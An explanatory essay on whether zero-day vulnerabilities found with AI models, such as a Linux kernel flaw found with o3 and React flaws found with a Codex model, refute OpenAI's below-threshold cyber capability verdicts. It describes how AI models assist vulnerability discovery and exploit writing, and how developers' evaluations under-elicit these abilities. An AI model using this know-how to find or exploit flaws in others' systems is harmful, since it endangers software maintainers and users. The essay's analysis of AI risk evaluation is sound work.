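# Do isolated zero-day finds contradict below-threshold cyber capability verdicts?

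## What a zero-day find is and what a below-threshold verdict says

Companies that build large AI models test new ones for dangerous abilities before release, including the ability to break into computer systems. Several set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of skill at which they must add protections, and then publish a judgement on whether each new model reaches it. A judgement that the model does not reach it is a below-threshold verdict. Outsiders have sometimes used a model with such a verdict to find a flaw in real software that the software's maintainers did not know about. Critics treat such a find as proof that the verdict was wrong. Defenders answer that the verdict stands because the company had not ruled out such finds.

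A reader judging between the outsider and the company needs to know how much of an attack the outsider has achieved and exactly what the company denied.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something it should not. For example, a small online shop might run an open-source store package whose search box mistakenly pastes whatever a customer types straight into the command it sends to the shop's database. A search for "red shoes" works as intended, but if someone types a fragment of database code, the database runs it. The flaw exists from the day the programmers ship the package, whether or not anybody has noticed it. It is a zero-day for as long as the package's maintainers don't know about it, and during that time no fix exists and every shop that runs the package is exposed.

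A find means discovering and confirming such a flaw. For example, a researcher reads the package's code and suspects that the search box is vulnerable. She installs her own copy, types a stray quotation mark into the box, and gets an error that could only come from the database trying to run her text. She now knows that the flaw is real and where it is. The find ends there, usually with a report to the maintainers, without her having taken anything from anyone.

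An exploit is working code or input that uses the flaw to gain an effect the attacker wants. Here it might be a search string that creates a new administrator account. Writing an exploit might take an afternoon for a flaw this simple, but others take weeks or are never exploited. The exploit in this example only lets the attacker log in as administrator of the shop's website.

An end-to-end operation is the whole attack, from first access to final objective. The attacker picks the shop, sends the exploit, logs in, uploads a small program that lets him run commands on the server, reads the keys to the shop's cloud storage, and copies out the customer records, ideally without setting off an alarm. Only one of those steps uses the flaw in the search box. He could also get in without a zero-day, by using an old flaw whose fix the shop never installed or a password that an employee left in a shared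 file.

### How a developer reaches a verdict

A company can't let its model attack a real power grid to see whether it could wreck one, so it tests the model on proxies. The cheapest proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. A more ambitious proxy is the cyber range, a simulated network on which the model attempts an attack of several steps while testers score how far it gets.

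The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) describes how the company gets from such tests to a verdict. Staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. They are supposed to make a serious effort to elicit what the model can do, using the highest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps). The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with human experts or outside evaluators. If the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, the group may reach a verdict without further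 work.

OpenAI describes the verdict as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine it. The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the committee, though the board can reverse the decision.

A published verdict such as "the model does not reach the threshold" can therefore mean several things, and much of the disagreement over zero-day finds comes from people interpreting it differently.

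A below-threshold verdict can mean that the model lacks the capability the threshold describes. OpenAI's framework supports this reading, since it allows the committee to conclude that a model "does not have High or Critical capability". One clear demonstration of that capability would refute such a conclusion.

The statement can also mean only that testing did not show the ability. OpenAI supports this reading in the same document when it calls any one-time attempt at elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. If an outsider later gets the model to do what the testers could not, the statement remains true as a report of the tests, but it loses most of its value as reassurance, and so does the next verdict from the same tests.

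The verdict can instead mean that the risk is acceptable, which depends not only on ability but also on who has access, which safeguards are in place, and how bad the outcome could be. OpenAI treats this as a separate step. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, has it weigh the risk that remains after safeguards. A model well over a threshold can pass that step if the safeguards are good enough, so a finding of acceptable risk is little evidence of what the model can do.

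OpenAI's practice does not fully match any one of these readings. In the governance document, OpenAI states that it has, out of caution, treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. It did so in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it announced that it "cannot rule out" the top level of cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. If a company always followed this rule, its below-threshold verdict would be a strong claim that it had looked for the ability and ruled it out. That is hard to reconcile with the admission that OpenAI's tests set only a lower bound.

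OpenAI notes that failing some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even though passing them would not show that it has. For example, a model that cannot break into a toy network presumably cannot break into a defended one. This inference holds only if the model performed at its full ability on the toy network and the toy network requires the same skill as the threshold.

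### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, and a model can cross each in either of two ways. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way is to automate whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened" targets. The other is to automate "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A hardened target is a system with up-to-date software and active defences. OpenAI fears that models at this level could multiply the attacks that already happen and tip the balance between attackers and defenders. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI may release it.

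The vulnerability route in OpenAI's text requires both discovery and exploitation. A find stops short of a working exploit, so it meets only half of that requirement. The route also requires automation, which a find does not show if a person steered the model and sifted its output. The flaws must be "operationally relevant", which presumably means useful to a real attacker, but OpenAI defines neither that phrase nor "reasonably hardened". However, the word "including" comes before the two routes, so a model could also qualify by removing bottlenecks in a way that OpenAI did not list.

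The Critical threshold is much higher. A model meets it if, with tools and no human intervention, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post in which the company first placed a model at this level, describes the zero-day criterion as finding unknown flaws and developing ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

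The term "zero-day" thus appears only in the Critical threshold, which requires many finished exploits. The High threshold requires relevant vulnerabilities, but they need not be new. Anyone who uses a single find to argue that a model was wrongly placed below High has to rely on the words "discovery and exploitation". Other companies set different thresholds, so the same find can have different implications for their verdicts.

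Both thresholds rest on a definition of severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this bar high on purpose and handles lesser harms by other means. A model could help a burglar empty the online shop and still fall far short of it. But the harm figure may affect a verdict less than it seems to. OpenAI's governance framework reuses the High and Critical wording almost unchanged, under a definition of risk that starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The one notable addition, at the High level, is that the model gives a substantial boost to "small organizations". If nearly the same description of ability can be used with both definitions of harm, then a verdict depends on whether the model meets that description.

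### The verdict on o3

The verdict on o3 is a good example because OpenAI published its tests in some detail and an outside researcher soon afterwards used the model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system. OpenAI now states in the model's online documentation that the system is no longer in production, and the company has rated later models higher, up to Critical for Astra.

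OpenAI (2025) released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the new framework. This was the first launch under that framework. In the accompanying system card, which reports the developer's safety tests, OpenAI states that the Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in cybersecurity. The evidence came from CTFs, two cyber ranges, and an outside firm, Pattern Labs (now called Irregular).

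| Test | Measure | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs, high-school level | solved, given 12 attempts | 89% | 80% |
| CTFs, collegiate level | solved, given 12 attempts | 68% | 55% |
| CTFs, professional level | solved, given 12 attempts | 59% | 41% |
| Range: online retailer | solved unaided or with hints | no | no |
| Range: privilege escalation | solved unaided or with hints | no | no |
| Pattern Labs: evading detection | average success rate | 51% | 51% |
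| Pattern Labs: simulated network attack | average success rate | 29% | 25% |
| Pattern Labs: finding and exploiting flaws | average success rate | 29% | 34% |

The CTF set held more than 100 publicly available puzzles, including breaking into web applications, taking programs apart to find weaknesses, and attacking encryption. The model worked on a machine with the usual hacking tools but no web browsing, since it could have looked up the answers. A puzzle counts as solved if any one of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 12 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². A puzzle that the model solves only once in 12 tries on average would therefore still count as solved about 65% of the time. This lenient measure is reasonable for estimating danger, since an attacker can also try again, but it means that the 59% is not directly comparable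 with Pattern Labs' 29%.

The models did worse on the ranges. The larger range imitates the network of a small online retailer, much like the shop above but without the zero-day. The attacker starts with control of one machine inside the network, finds an unprotected server that holds an administrator's password, logs in to the shop's dashboard, uses a publicly documented flaw to upload a program that runs commands, and from there reaches customer data in the cloud. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these steps is new. The scenario is hard because the attacker doesn't know where the weaknesses are and has to put the steps in order on a realistic network. OpenAI ran it 30 times in each of three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan as a hint, and with partial code for the solution. Neither model finished without the code. With hints they got further, but they got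 stuck when trying to run their own commands on the web server.

The other range was designed to be easier. It has two machines, a password in an open file, and a planted flaw in a system service that gives full control of the second machine. Both models also failed this range until the testers gave them solution code, although o4-mini, working unaided, reached every milestone except getting the final exploit to work.

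OpenAI says it reached the verdict because neither model could "sufficiently succeed" in the professional-level CTFs or solve a range without solver code. The claim about ranges is easy to check against the results. The claim about CTFs is harder to check because OpenAI gives no pass mark in the text of the card or in the framework, so a reader cannot tell how far 59% fell short. OpenAI also repeats its caveat that the results are probably lower bounds, and that longer runs or better scaffolding could bring out more capability.

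Pattern Labs had its own set of 36 challenges. OpenAI reports that o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular reports in its own write-up of these tests that the models, when given a target's source code, occasionally built a private copy of the target to practise on, as a competent human would. At other times they found a key piece of information needed for further access and then ignored it.

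OpenAI and Irregular report the conclusion slightly differently. In OpenAI's summary, Pattern Labs judged that o3 would give "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". This describes uplift, meaning how much better or more cheaply a person can do a task with the model than without it. Irregular itself writes that the two models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool", which describes risk. Both statements are compatible with o3 finding a flaw. OpenAI also gave the American and British government AI institutes early access for cyber testing, but included none of their results in the card.

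Measured against the High threshold, this evidence is fairly strong on end-to-end operations. A model that cannot finish a two-machine exercise with a hint sheet is unlikely to automate attacks on defended networks, unless the testers elicited its abilities poorly. The evidence on discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities is considerably weaker, because the CTFs are puzzles built to be solvable and o3 solved more than half of the hardest group when it could retry. OpenAI also did not have the model search widely used code for an unreported flaw in either of its own tests.

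## The case that an outside find refutes the verdict

OpenAI placed o3 below High in April 2025 without having asked the model to look for unreported flaws in widely used code. A month later, the security researcher Sean Heelan asked the version of o3 that OpenAI sold to customers to do so, and it found a zero-day in the Linux kernel. He described the work in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (the string in the title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The find gives critics of developers' safety tests a clear counterexample.

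### The argument in steps

Critics tend to make the point in a line or two and leave the reasoning unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. A developer that publishes a below-threshold verdict is telling the public that its model lacks serious offensive ability.
2. Finding an unknown flaw in software that many people depend on is a serious offensive ability.
3. An outsider got the model to find such a flaw, with less access to the model than the developer's own testers had.
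4. So either the verdict is false, or the developer's tests failed to elicit what the model can do.

Much of the argument's strength comes from Heelan having less access than OpenAI's testers. He used a public interface, without the less restricted model or the scaffolding that OpenAI's framework prescribes for its testers. They could have sent every prompt he sent, so OpenAI can't attribute his find to privileged access. At most, he was more skilled at this particular task or more patient.

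A developer can deny that its verdict is false by saying it meant only that its tests did not show the ability. But it then concedes that the tests missed an ability a customer could get.

The critics also have a decent case for reading a below-threshold verdict as a claim about the model, because the verdict lets OpenAI release the model without the safeguards that High requires. A customer or regulator who reads the verdict will probably take it as reassurance about the model, not as a note on the testing.

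Defenders of the verdicts mostly reject the claim that a find by itself counts as the kind of serious offensive ability the developer said the model lacked. The strength of the critics' case on this point depends on what the outsiders did.

### Heelan's experiment with o3

Heelan set out to run a quick benchmark of OpenAI's newly released o3, not to find a new flaw. He tested it on vulnerabilities he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Of the several he had found, the one he describes in detail, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. He considered it a good test because an attacker could reach it over the network and spotting it takes several steps of reasoning, though he could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes.

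He could not give o3 the whole kernel, since the model can take in only so much text and does worse as the amount grows. He gave it the code that handles a client's login request, the functions that code calls directly or indirectly, to a depth of three, and the code that reads incoming requests and passes them on, about 3,300 lines in all. He chose the code by a fixed rule because he wanted to know how o3 would do inside an automated tool, which would need such a rule.

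He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, briefly explained what ksmbd is and what to assume an attacker could control, and urged it to report nothing rather than something false. He had not tested whether these instructions helped, and compares writing them to saying a prayer. The model had no tools or scaffolding. He ran the same query 100 times.

o3 found the known flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. Heelan reports that in another 66 it concluded that there was no bug, and that the remaining 28 reports were false positives. Those figures add up to 102, which he doesn't explain (a run may have produced more than one report). The discrepancy is too small to change the picture. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan also mentions that he had deleted the file of code and had to regenerate it for publication, so anyone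 who repeats the experiment may get slightly different numbers.

Heelan then made the task harder by supplying the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines. o3 found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100. But one of the reports from the other runs described a flaw he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899, in which the server can discard the record of a logged-in user while another connection is still using it. The kernel's maintainers have since fixed it. Heelan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a vulnerability of that nature before.

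When he read o3's report on the second flaw, he also realised that the fix he had proposed for the first would not have been enough, because two connections can share one login. He had overlooked this even though he had exploited the same property in an earlier ksmbd flaw. He went back through the earlier runs and found that some of o3's reports repeated his error and others avoided it. He concludes that he would "in theory" have done a better job with o3 than without it, but adds that with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice his mistake.

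Heelan contributed considerably to the find. He chose the code, named the class of flaw to look for, supplied the threat model (the account of what an attacker can do), and read the reports. Reading them was real work, because by his estimate the ratio of signal to noise was about 1 to 50. He reports no exploit in his post. The text o3 wrote includes the claim that an attacker could use the flaw to run code inside the kernel, but Heelan did not demonstrate this there. He took up exploits in a separate experiment in 2026.

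A reader who commented under the post argued that Heelan, not the model, had discovered the flaw, by going through the false alarms from a test built around a very similar flaw. The objection has some merit, since Heelan was looking in the right file for the right kind of flaw because he had already found one there. But he had the same head start as the model and had missed the flaw when he studied the same code by hand. Heelan replied that he treats language models like fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. He said that if there is a reliable way to check the outputs, you can sample many of them and it doesn't matter that 99% are nonsense.

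If Heelan is right to treat the search as sampling, OpenAI's tests were likely to miss the ability, because something that happens about once in 100 runs will usually not happen in the 12 attempts OpenAI allowed on each puzzle. So the experiment is good evidence that the tests missed something o3 could do. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's verdict was false, because the High threshold concerns automated discovery and exploitation, while Heelan showed only discovery, with a person setting up the runs and checking the results.

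### The complaint about the tests

The most careful version of the critics' case, Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), doesn't rely on zero-days. Stein-Perlman checked whether the results in reports published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported the companies' conclusions. He posted it on 9 June 2025, a few weeks after Heelan's find. His main complaint is that the companies don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, or say what results would have changed their minds.

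On OpenAI's cyber verdicts, he takes up the stated ground that the models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level CTFs. He points out that Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long researched answers, solved 70% of those puzzles without internet access, and that OpenAI never says what score would count as dangerous. (o3 had scored 59%.)

Stein-Perlman finds the same gap at DeepMind and Anthropic, to different degrees. DeepMind's cyber results were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, but the company did not state its thresholds either. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 performed "generally higher" than Sonnet 3.7 on three network ranges. Since Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, he infers that Opus 4 must have done well, and he calls Anthropic's reasons for ruling out dangerous ability very unclear.

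OpenAI later disclosed slightly more in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), which states that the model's CTF performance was strong but "does not reach our threshold for potentially High cyber capability". This confirms that a pass mark exists, though the card's text does not give the number.

Stein-Perlman also criticizes how companies elicit models' capabilities. He argues that they sometimes withhold tools that a real user would have, or let a model fail by giving up early or by putting its answer in the wrong format. In his most striking cyber example, other researchers repeated Meta's tests with more effort, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. But Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model did not in fact have dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was true even though its tests could not support it.

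The example matters for the refutation argument because it shows that a critic can prove a developer's tests were poor without showing that the model was over the threshold. Stein-Perlman claims only that the reports don't support the verdicts, not that the verdicts are wrong. When he asks himself what follows, he answers that he has no particular conclusion.

A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post, "sanxiyn", was less cautious, writing that developers' cyber results reflect poor elicitation, since Claude Sonnet 4 can find zero-days and "we are now in process of disclosing" some. Anyone who couldn't get the model to do it, the commenter added, lacked the skill. But the commenter doesn't name the software, the flaws or the method, or say who "we" are. Ongoing disclosure would explain some of these omissions, since researchers normally keep a flaw private until there is a fix. Still, the claim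 remains unverified, so it can't count as evidence against Anthropic's assessment of the model.

Two months later, the company XBOW made the same argument about a different model and offered measurements. XBOW sells an automated system that attacks clients' websites, with permission, to find their weak points. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, De Moor and Ziegler (2025) agree with OpenAI's modest assessment of GPT-5's cyber skills when the model is used in isolation. But they report that when XBOW put GPT-5 inside its own platform, its agent's performance doubled, and the agent worked faster and more consistently.

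XBOW was promoting its product. The blogger strayvoltage, in *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, suspects that most of what XBOW calls zero-days are simple bugs in individual web applications, which security people would not usually call zero-days. One of XBOW's showcase finds amounted to requesting a file from a web service's own server and receiving it. The blogger also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 solved none of OpenAI's cyber ranges unaided. Even so, XBOW's argument is hard for OpenAI to dismiss on principle, because OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the best available scaffolding, and a platform that doubles performance is presumably better scaffolding than whatever it replaced.

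### Finds with other models below High

Later cases make Heelan's result harder to dismiss. The best documented involves GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI placed below its High threshold for cybersecurity on 18 November 2025. In the system card, OpenAI described it as the most capable model in cybersecurity it had deployed so far and said it expected other models to cross the threshold in the near future.

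The tests had grown harder since o3, and this model did much better on them. It passed the online-retailer range that o3 had failed, along with most of the other ranges. But Irregular, the outside firm that had also tested o3, found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The model succeeded 41% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and solved none of the six hard challenges. According to the card, Irregular concluded that these results did not suggest the model could "enable the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

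On 11 December, a little over three weeks later, the maintainers of React, a very widely used toolkit for building websites, published three new vulnerabilities in its server-side code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) credits the discovery to Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the payments-wallet firm Privy, working with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents.

MacPherson wanted to see how well the model could help him study a different React flaw, which the maintainers had announced the week before. According to OpenAI, he first showed the model the fix and asked which vulnerability it addressed, then tried many more prompts, refining them as he went. Neither approach worked. He then led the model through the steps a professional would take, which were to set up a local test copy, work out where an attacker could get in, and fuzz those places. The software behaved in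 ways he had not expected, and within a week he had found the new vulnerabilities.

React (2025) rated one of the flaws, which could make a server reveal its own source code, as medium severity, at 5.3 on the standard ten-point scale. Others could hang a server. MacPherson (2025), in *Finding React vulnerabilities as part of our security work at Privy*, describes those as high severity and notes that other researchers found some of them independently. None of this is close to taking over a hardened network. But the source-code flaw narrows the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it, because the request that confirms the flaw also returns the code, which some attackers would want.

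This case supports the critics better than Heelan's in one respect. As OpenAI reports it, Irregular's conclusion was about whether the model could "enable" discovery and exploitation, which requires less than automating them. A person who finds flaws in React with the model's help looks like an example of enabling. Defenders of the verdict have to argue that the flaws were not "operationally relevant", or that the model did not contribute enough.

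MacPherson's account supports the second defence. He writes that the model did not "find" the vulnerabilities on its own, and that they came out of ordinary security practice in which it sped up routine but slow work. He calls the model GPT-5.1-Codex, while OpenAI calls it GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The difference hardly affects the argument, because OpenAI placed even Max, which it considered the most capable model it had deployed, below High.

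The card also contains evidence that Irregular's outside test did not show everything the model could do. Compaction lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max condense its earlier work and continue when its context window fills up, and OpenAI names the model's better handling of long tasks as a main reason for its improved cyber results. Irregular did not make full use of compaction, and OpenAI acknowledges that doing so could have raised the scores. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended continued work to ensure that outside testers bring out what the models can do. OpenAI also wrote, seven months after o3's release, that it was still developing tests for discovering "advanced and operationally critical vulnerabilities", the kind of test that would have been most relevant to Heelan's find.

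OpenAI evidently saw no contradiction. It publicised MacPherson's work in the same post that launched GPT-5.2-Codex, and said there that this model, too, was below High. It presented the React finds as a benefit to defenders and acknowledged that the same abilities could help attackers.

An expert steered the model in both of these cases, but experts had a smaller role in two other sets of finds. *CyberGym* is a benchmark in which an AI agent receives real software with a known vulnerability and must write an input that makes it crash. *CyberGym* (2025) reports that some of these inputs crashed the software through flaws that nobody had recorded. After manual analysis, the researchers counted nine distinct zero-days. They then ran agents on current versions of open-source projects that an automated service already fuzzes. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. Together the two exercises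 yielded 34 confirmed zero-days.

OpenAI said in November that it expected models to reach High soon, which suggests that GPT-5 was below High at the time. Unlike the model Heelan used, the agents did not need anyone to guide them to a suspicious stretch of code, and the number of finds makes luck an unlikely explanation. However, the agents produced crashes, and while some crashes lead to exploits, many do not. The finds are therefore strong evidence that the agents can discover vulnerabilities, but little evidence that they can exploit them.

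The other source is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real software, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest. In the final round in August 2025, the systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA also reports that every team identified at least one real vulnerability that the organisers had not planted.

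The winner, Team Atlanta, found more real vulnerabilities than any other team. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3 as the models it used most. Theori, which found the most in Java software, relied chiefly on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. So o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had placed below High in April, were finding real flaws in August as part of systems that ran without human help. Theori's use of Sonnet 4 also makes the LessWrong commenter's claim a little more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

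It is hard to tell how much credit the models deserve. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Team Atlanta mostly used traditional methods such as fuzzing, with language models alongside them. Those methods found plenty of flaws before language models existed. A critic can reply that a verdict is supposed to cover the model with good tools, and that any attacker would use fuzzers. That seems right, but we would still need to know how the same system performs without the model to show that the model matters.

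Some finds that look similar don't belong on the list. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes how the firm's own test system unexpectedly found three zero-days in two open-source projects. Irregular tests models for OpenAI, but it does not name the models used here, so there is no verdict to compare the finds with. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 unexpectedly found a zero-day during a benchmark, in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows. That find counts against a below-threshold verdict only if OpenAI had issued one for GPT-5.5.

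### Helping experts and replacing them

Heelan provides the strongest support for the refutation argument, but he doesn't make the claim it needs. He thought o3 was a leap forward and that everyone in his field should start paying attention. But he told expert researchers that "the machines aren't about to replace you". In his view, o3 made them considerably more efficient. MacPherson says much the same about his own work, calling the model a "force multiplier".

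If a threshold were about uplift to experts, these accounts would be direct evidence that a model provided some. Heelan had searched the code by hand and missed a flaw that o3 then reported, and he learned from the report that his own fix was wrong. The amount of uplift is harder to judge because neither he nor MacPherson measured how long the work would have taken without the model, and Heelan also spent time reading dozens of false reports for each true one.

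The user's skill also matters. Irregular judged that o3 gave "only limited assistance" to a moderately skilled operator, but Heelan is considerably more skilled than that. He could recognise the one good report among many bad ones because he knew the code and had just found a similar flaw in it. Someone without that background might have dismissed it with the rest, or spent weeks chasing the false ones. So his experience doesn't contradict Irregular's statement, although it suggests that a test of moderately skilled users will miss much of what a model can do for better ones.

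It is even harder for the critics to show that the find crosses a threshold about automation, such as OpenAI's High, because an expert chose the code and checked the output. The critics can fairly answer that part of Heelan's contribution was mechanical by design. He selected the code by a rule that a program could follow, and in the second experiment he gave the model all the request handlers at once. A person was then needed mostly to check the output. For flaws that crash a program, a machine can do much of that checking too, as the systems in DARPA's contest did. The kernel flaw is probably harder to confirm automatically, because it depends on two connections acting at the right moment.

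Expert uplift could still count towards High if it removed a bottleneck that OpenAI did not list. If the shortage of people who can find kernel flaws is one, a model that helps each of them find more would ease it. But the model would have to remove the bottleneck to count as High, and neither Heelan nor MacPherson claims that a model has done so. A critic could reasonably object that making experts faster is already dangerous enough, but that is an objection to where OpenAI set the threshold, and o3 could still have been below it.

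## The case that a find tests a different capability

Defenders of a below-threshold verdict can accept everything Heelan and MacPherson reported. They argue that the company's claim was about attacks, which neither man carried out.

The reply is strongest when it combines four points. An attack fails if any necessary stage fails, so a model that is good at one stage may not make attacks much more likely to succeed. OpenAI wrote its thresholds with severe harm in mind, and a model can be very good at finding flaws without making such harm more likely. Uplift is only what the model adds, and attackers could already break into networks without it. If an expert chose the code and picked out the one good report, the find doesn't show that the model can do the same work alone.

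Defenders of a below-threshold verdict can argue this and still agree that finding zero-days is a dangerous skill. Whether their argument works depends on how much that skill contributes to an attack, which researchers have tried to estimate in terms of both cost and probability.

### What each stage costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for looking at whole attacks. They say tests of AI models focus heavily on exploiting flaws and cover too little of the rest of an attack, and that a defender can't tell from a high score on a puzzle which real attacks are about to get easier. The paper is about testing models in general, not zero-day finds, but defenders of the below-threshold verdicts need the same argument.

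They divide an attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and look for bottlenecks, the stages that pose significant hurdles for the attacker. They weigh stages by cost because they think the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it makes expensive stages cheap. Sophisticated attacks have mostly been the work of well-funded groups, since some stages take experts months. Many more people can afford an attack if a model does such a stage in an afternoon, but the total cost hardly changes if the model speeds up a stage that was already cheap.

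To find out which stages of an attack are expensive, researchers asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI tools. The researchers then converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. In this survey, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources.

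| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | learns about the target | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | prepares the malicious code | 35.9% |
| Delivery | gets it to the target | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | uses a flaw to make it run | 9.8% |
| Installation | secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% |
| Command and control | sets up a channel for giving orders | 6.4% |
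| Actions on objectives | steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% |

The 9.8% for the exploitation stage covers using a flaw, which the attacker has to look for earlier. A defender of the verdicts would therefore misread the figure by citing it as evidence that flaws are a small part of the work. Rodriguez and colleagues give no separate figure for the search, but they list attacks on public-facing applications under weaponization, the most expensive stage.

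The framework also treats zero-day attacks as a separate type, alongside phishing, ransomware and others. It puts discovering the vulnerability first among the bottlenecks for this type and describes it as extremely difficult and time-consuming. The other bottlenecks are writing a reliable exploit, striking before a fix appears, keeping the flaw secret, and choosing targets. A find leaves all of those still to do, and a researcher who reports the flaw to its maintainers gives up the secrecy. So the framework supports the demand to look at the whole chain, but it also counts discovery as one of the hard parts of any attack that needs a zero-day.

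There is some evidence that skill at one stage of an attack is a poor guide to skill at another. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, then a new Google model, 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% at avoiding detection and 30% at writing malware, but only 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside analysis that put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a less clear lead in finding flaws. If skill differs this much between stages, a find can't establish that a model is good at the rest of an attack. By the same reasoning, a developer can't infer from a model's failure on a simulated network that it is bad at finding flaws.

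### Offline search and live networks

Heelan himself supplied one of the better arguments for the defenders. In January 2026 he followed up his kernel find with an experiment in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote working exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he uses the results to ask which parts of hacking will become "industrialised", meaning that an organisation's output would depend on how much model time it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs.

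He thinks that for this to happen, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, in a suitable environment and with the right tools, and a program must be able to check the solution quickly and accurately. Writing exploits meets both conditions. The agent works on its own copy of the software, so a failed attempt only uses up computing time. To check one kind of exploit, Heelan's program waited for a network connection that the JavaScript interpreter could not normally make, and counted the exploit as working if the connection arrived.

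An agent working inside somebody else's network can't do all its searching in advance. It has to try things in the real environment, where a wrong move can alert the defenders, who throw the agent out and may uncover the whole operation. Heelan's examples of such work include using an exploit to get in, moving from machine to machine, keeping access, and copying out data. He says his experiments provide less information about these tasks.

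A low success rate matters less when failed tries carry no risk of detection. Suppose, for illustration, that each try at a task has a 1% chance of success. Offline, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success, and he can keep trying. On a live network, suppose each failed try also carries a 10% chance that the defenders notice and end the attempt. Even if he is willing to keep trying indefinitely, his overall chance of success is then only about 9%, or 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.9). o3 reported the new kernel flaw once in 100 runs, a rate that is usable for searching code offline but very poor for moving through a defended network.

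But Heelan's distinction only partly supports the below-threshold verdicts. It groups writing an exploit with finding a flaw, because an attacker can do both offline. It therefore helps defend a verdict that a model can't automate end-to-end operations, but it doesn't help with the other route to OpenAI's High threshold, automated discovery and exploitation. If anything, it gives a reason to expect that a model good at finding flaws will soon be good at exploiting them too.

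Heelan is also tentative about how long live work will stay hard. He compares it to the job of the engineers who keep a company's servers running, where a mistake such as deleting the main database also can't be undone. He knew of no company that had entirely automated that job. If firms start selling agents that do it with general-purpose models, he would take this as a sign that the same models can probably handle many of the live parts of hacking.

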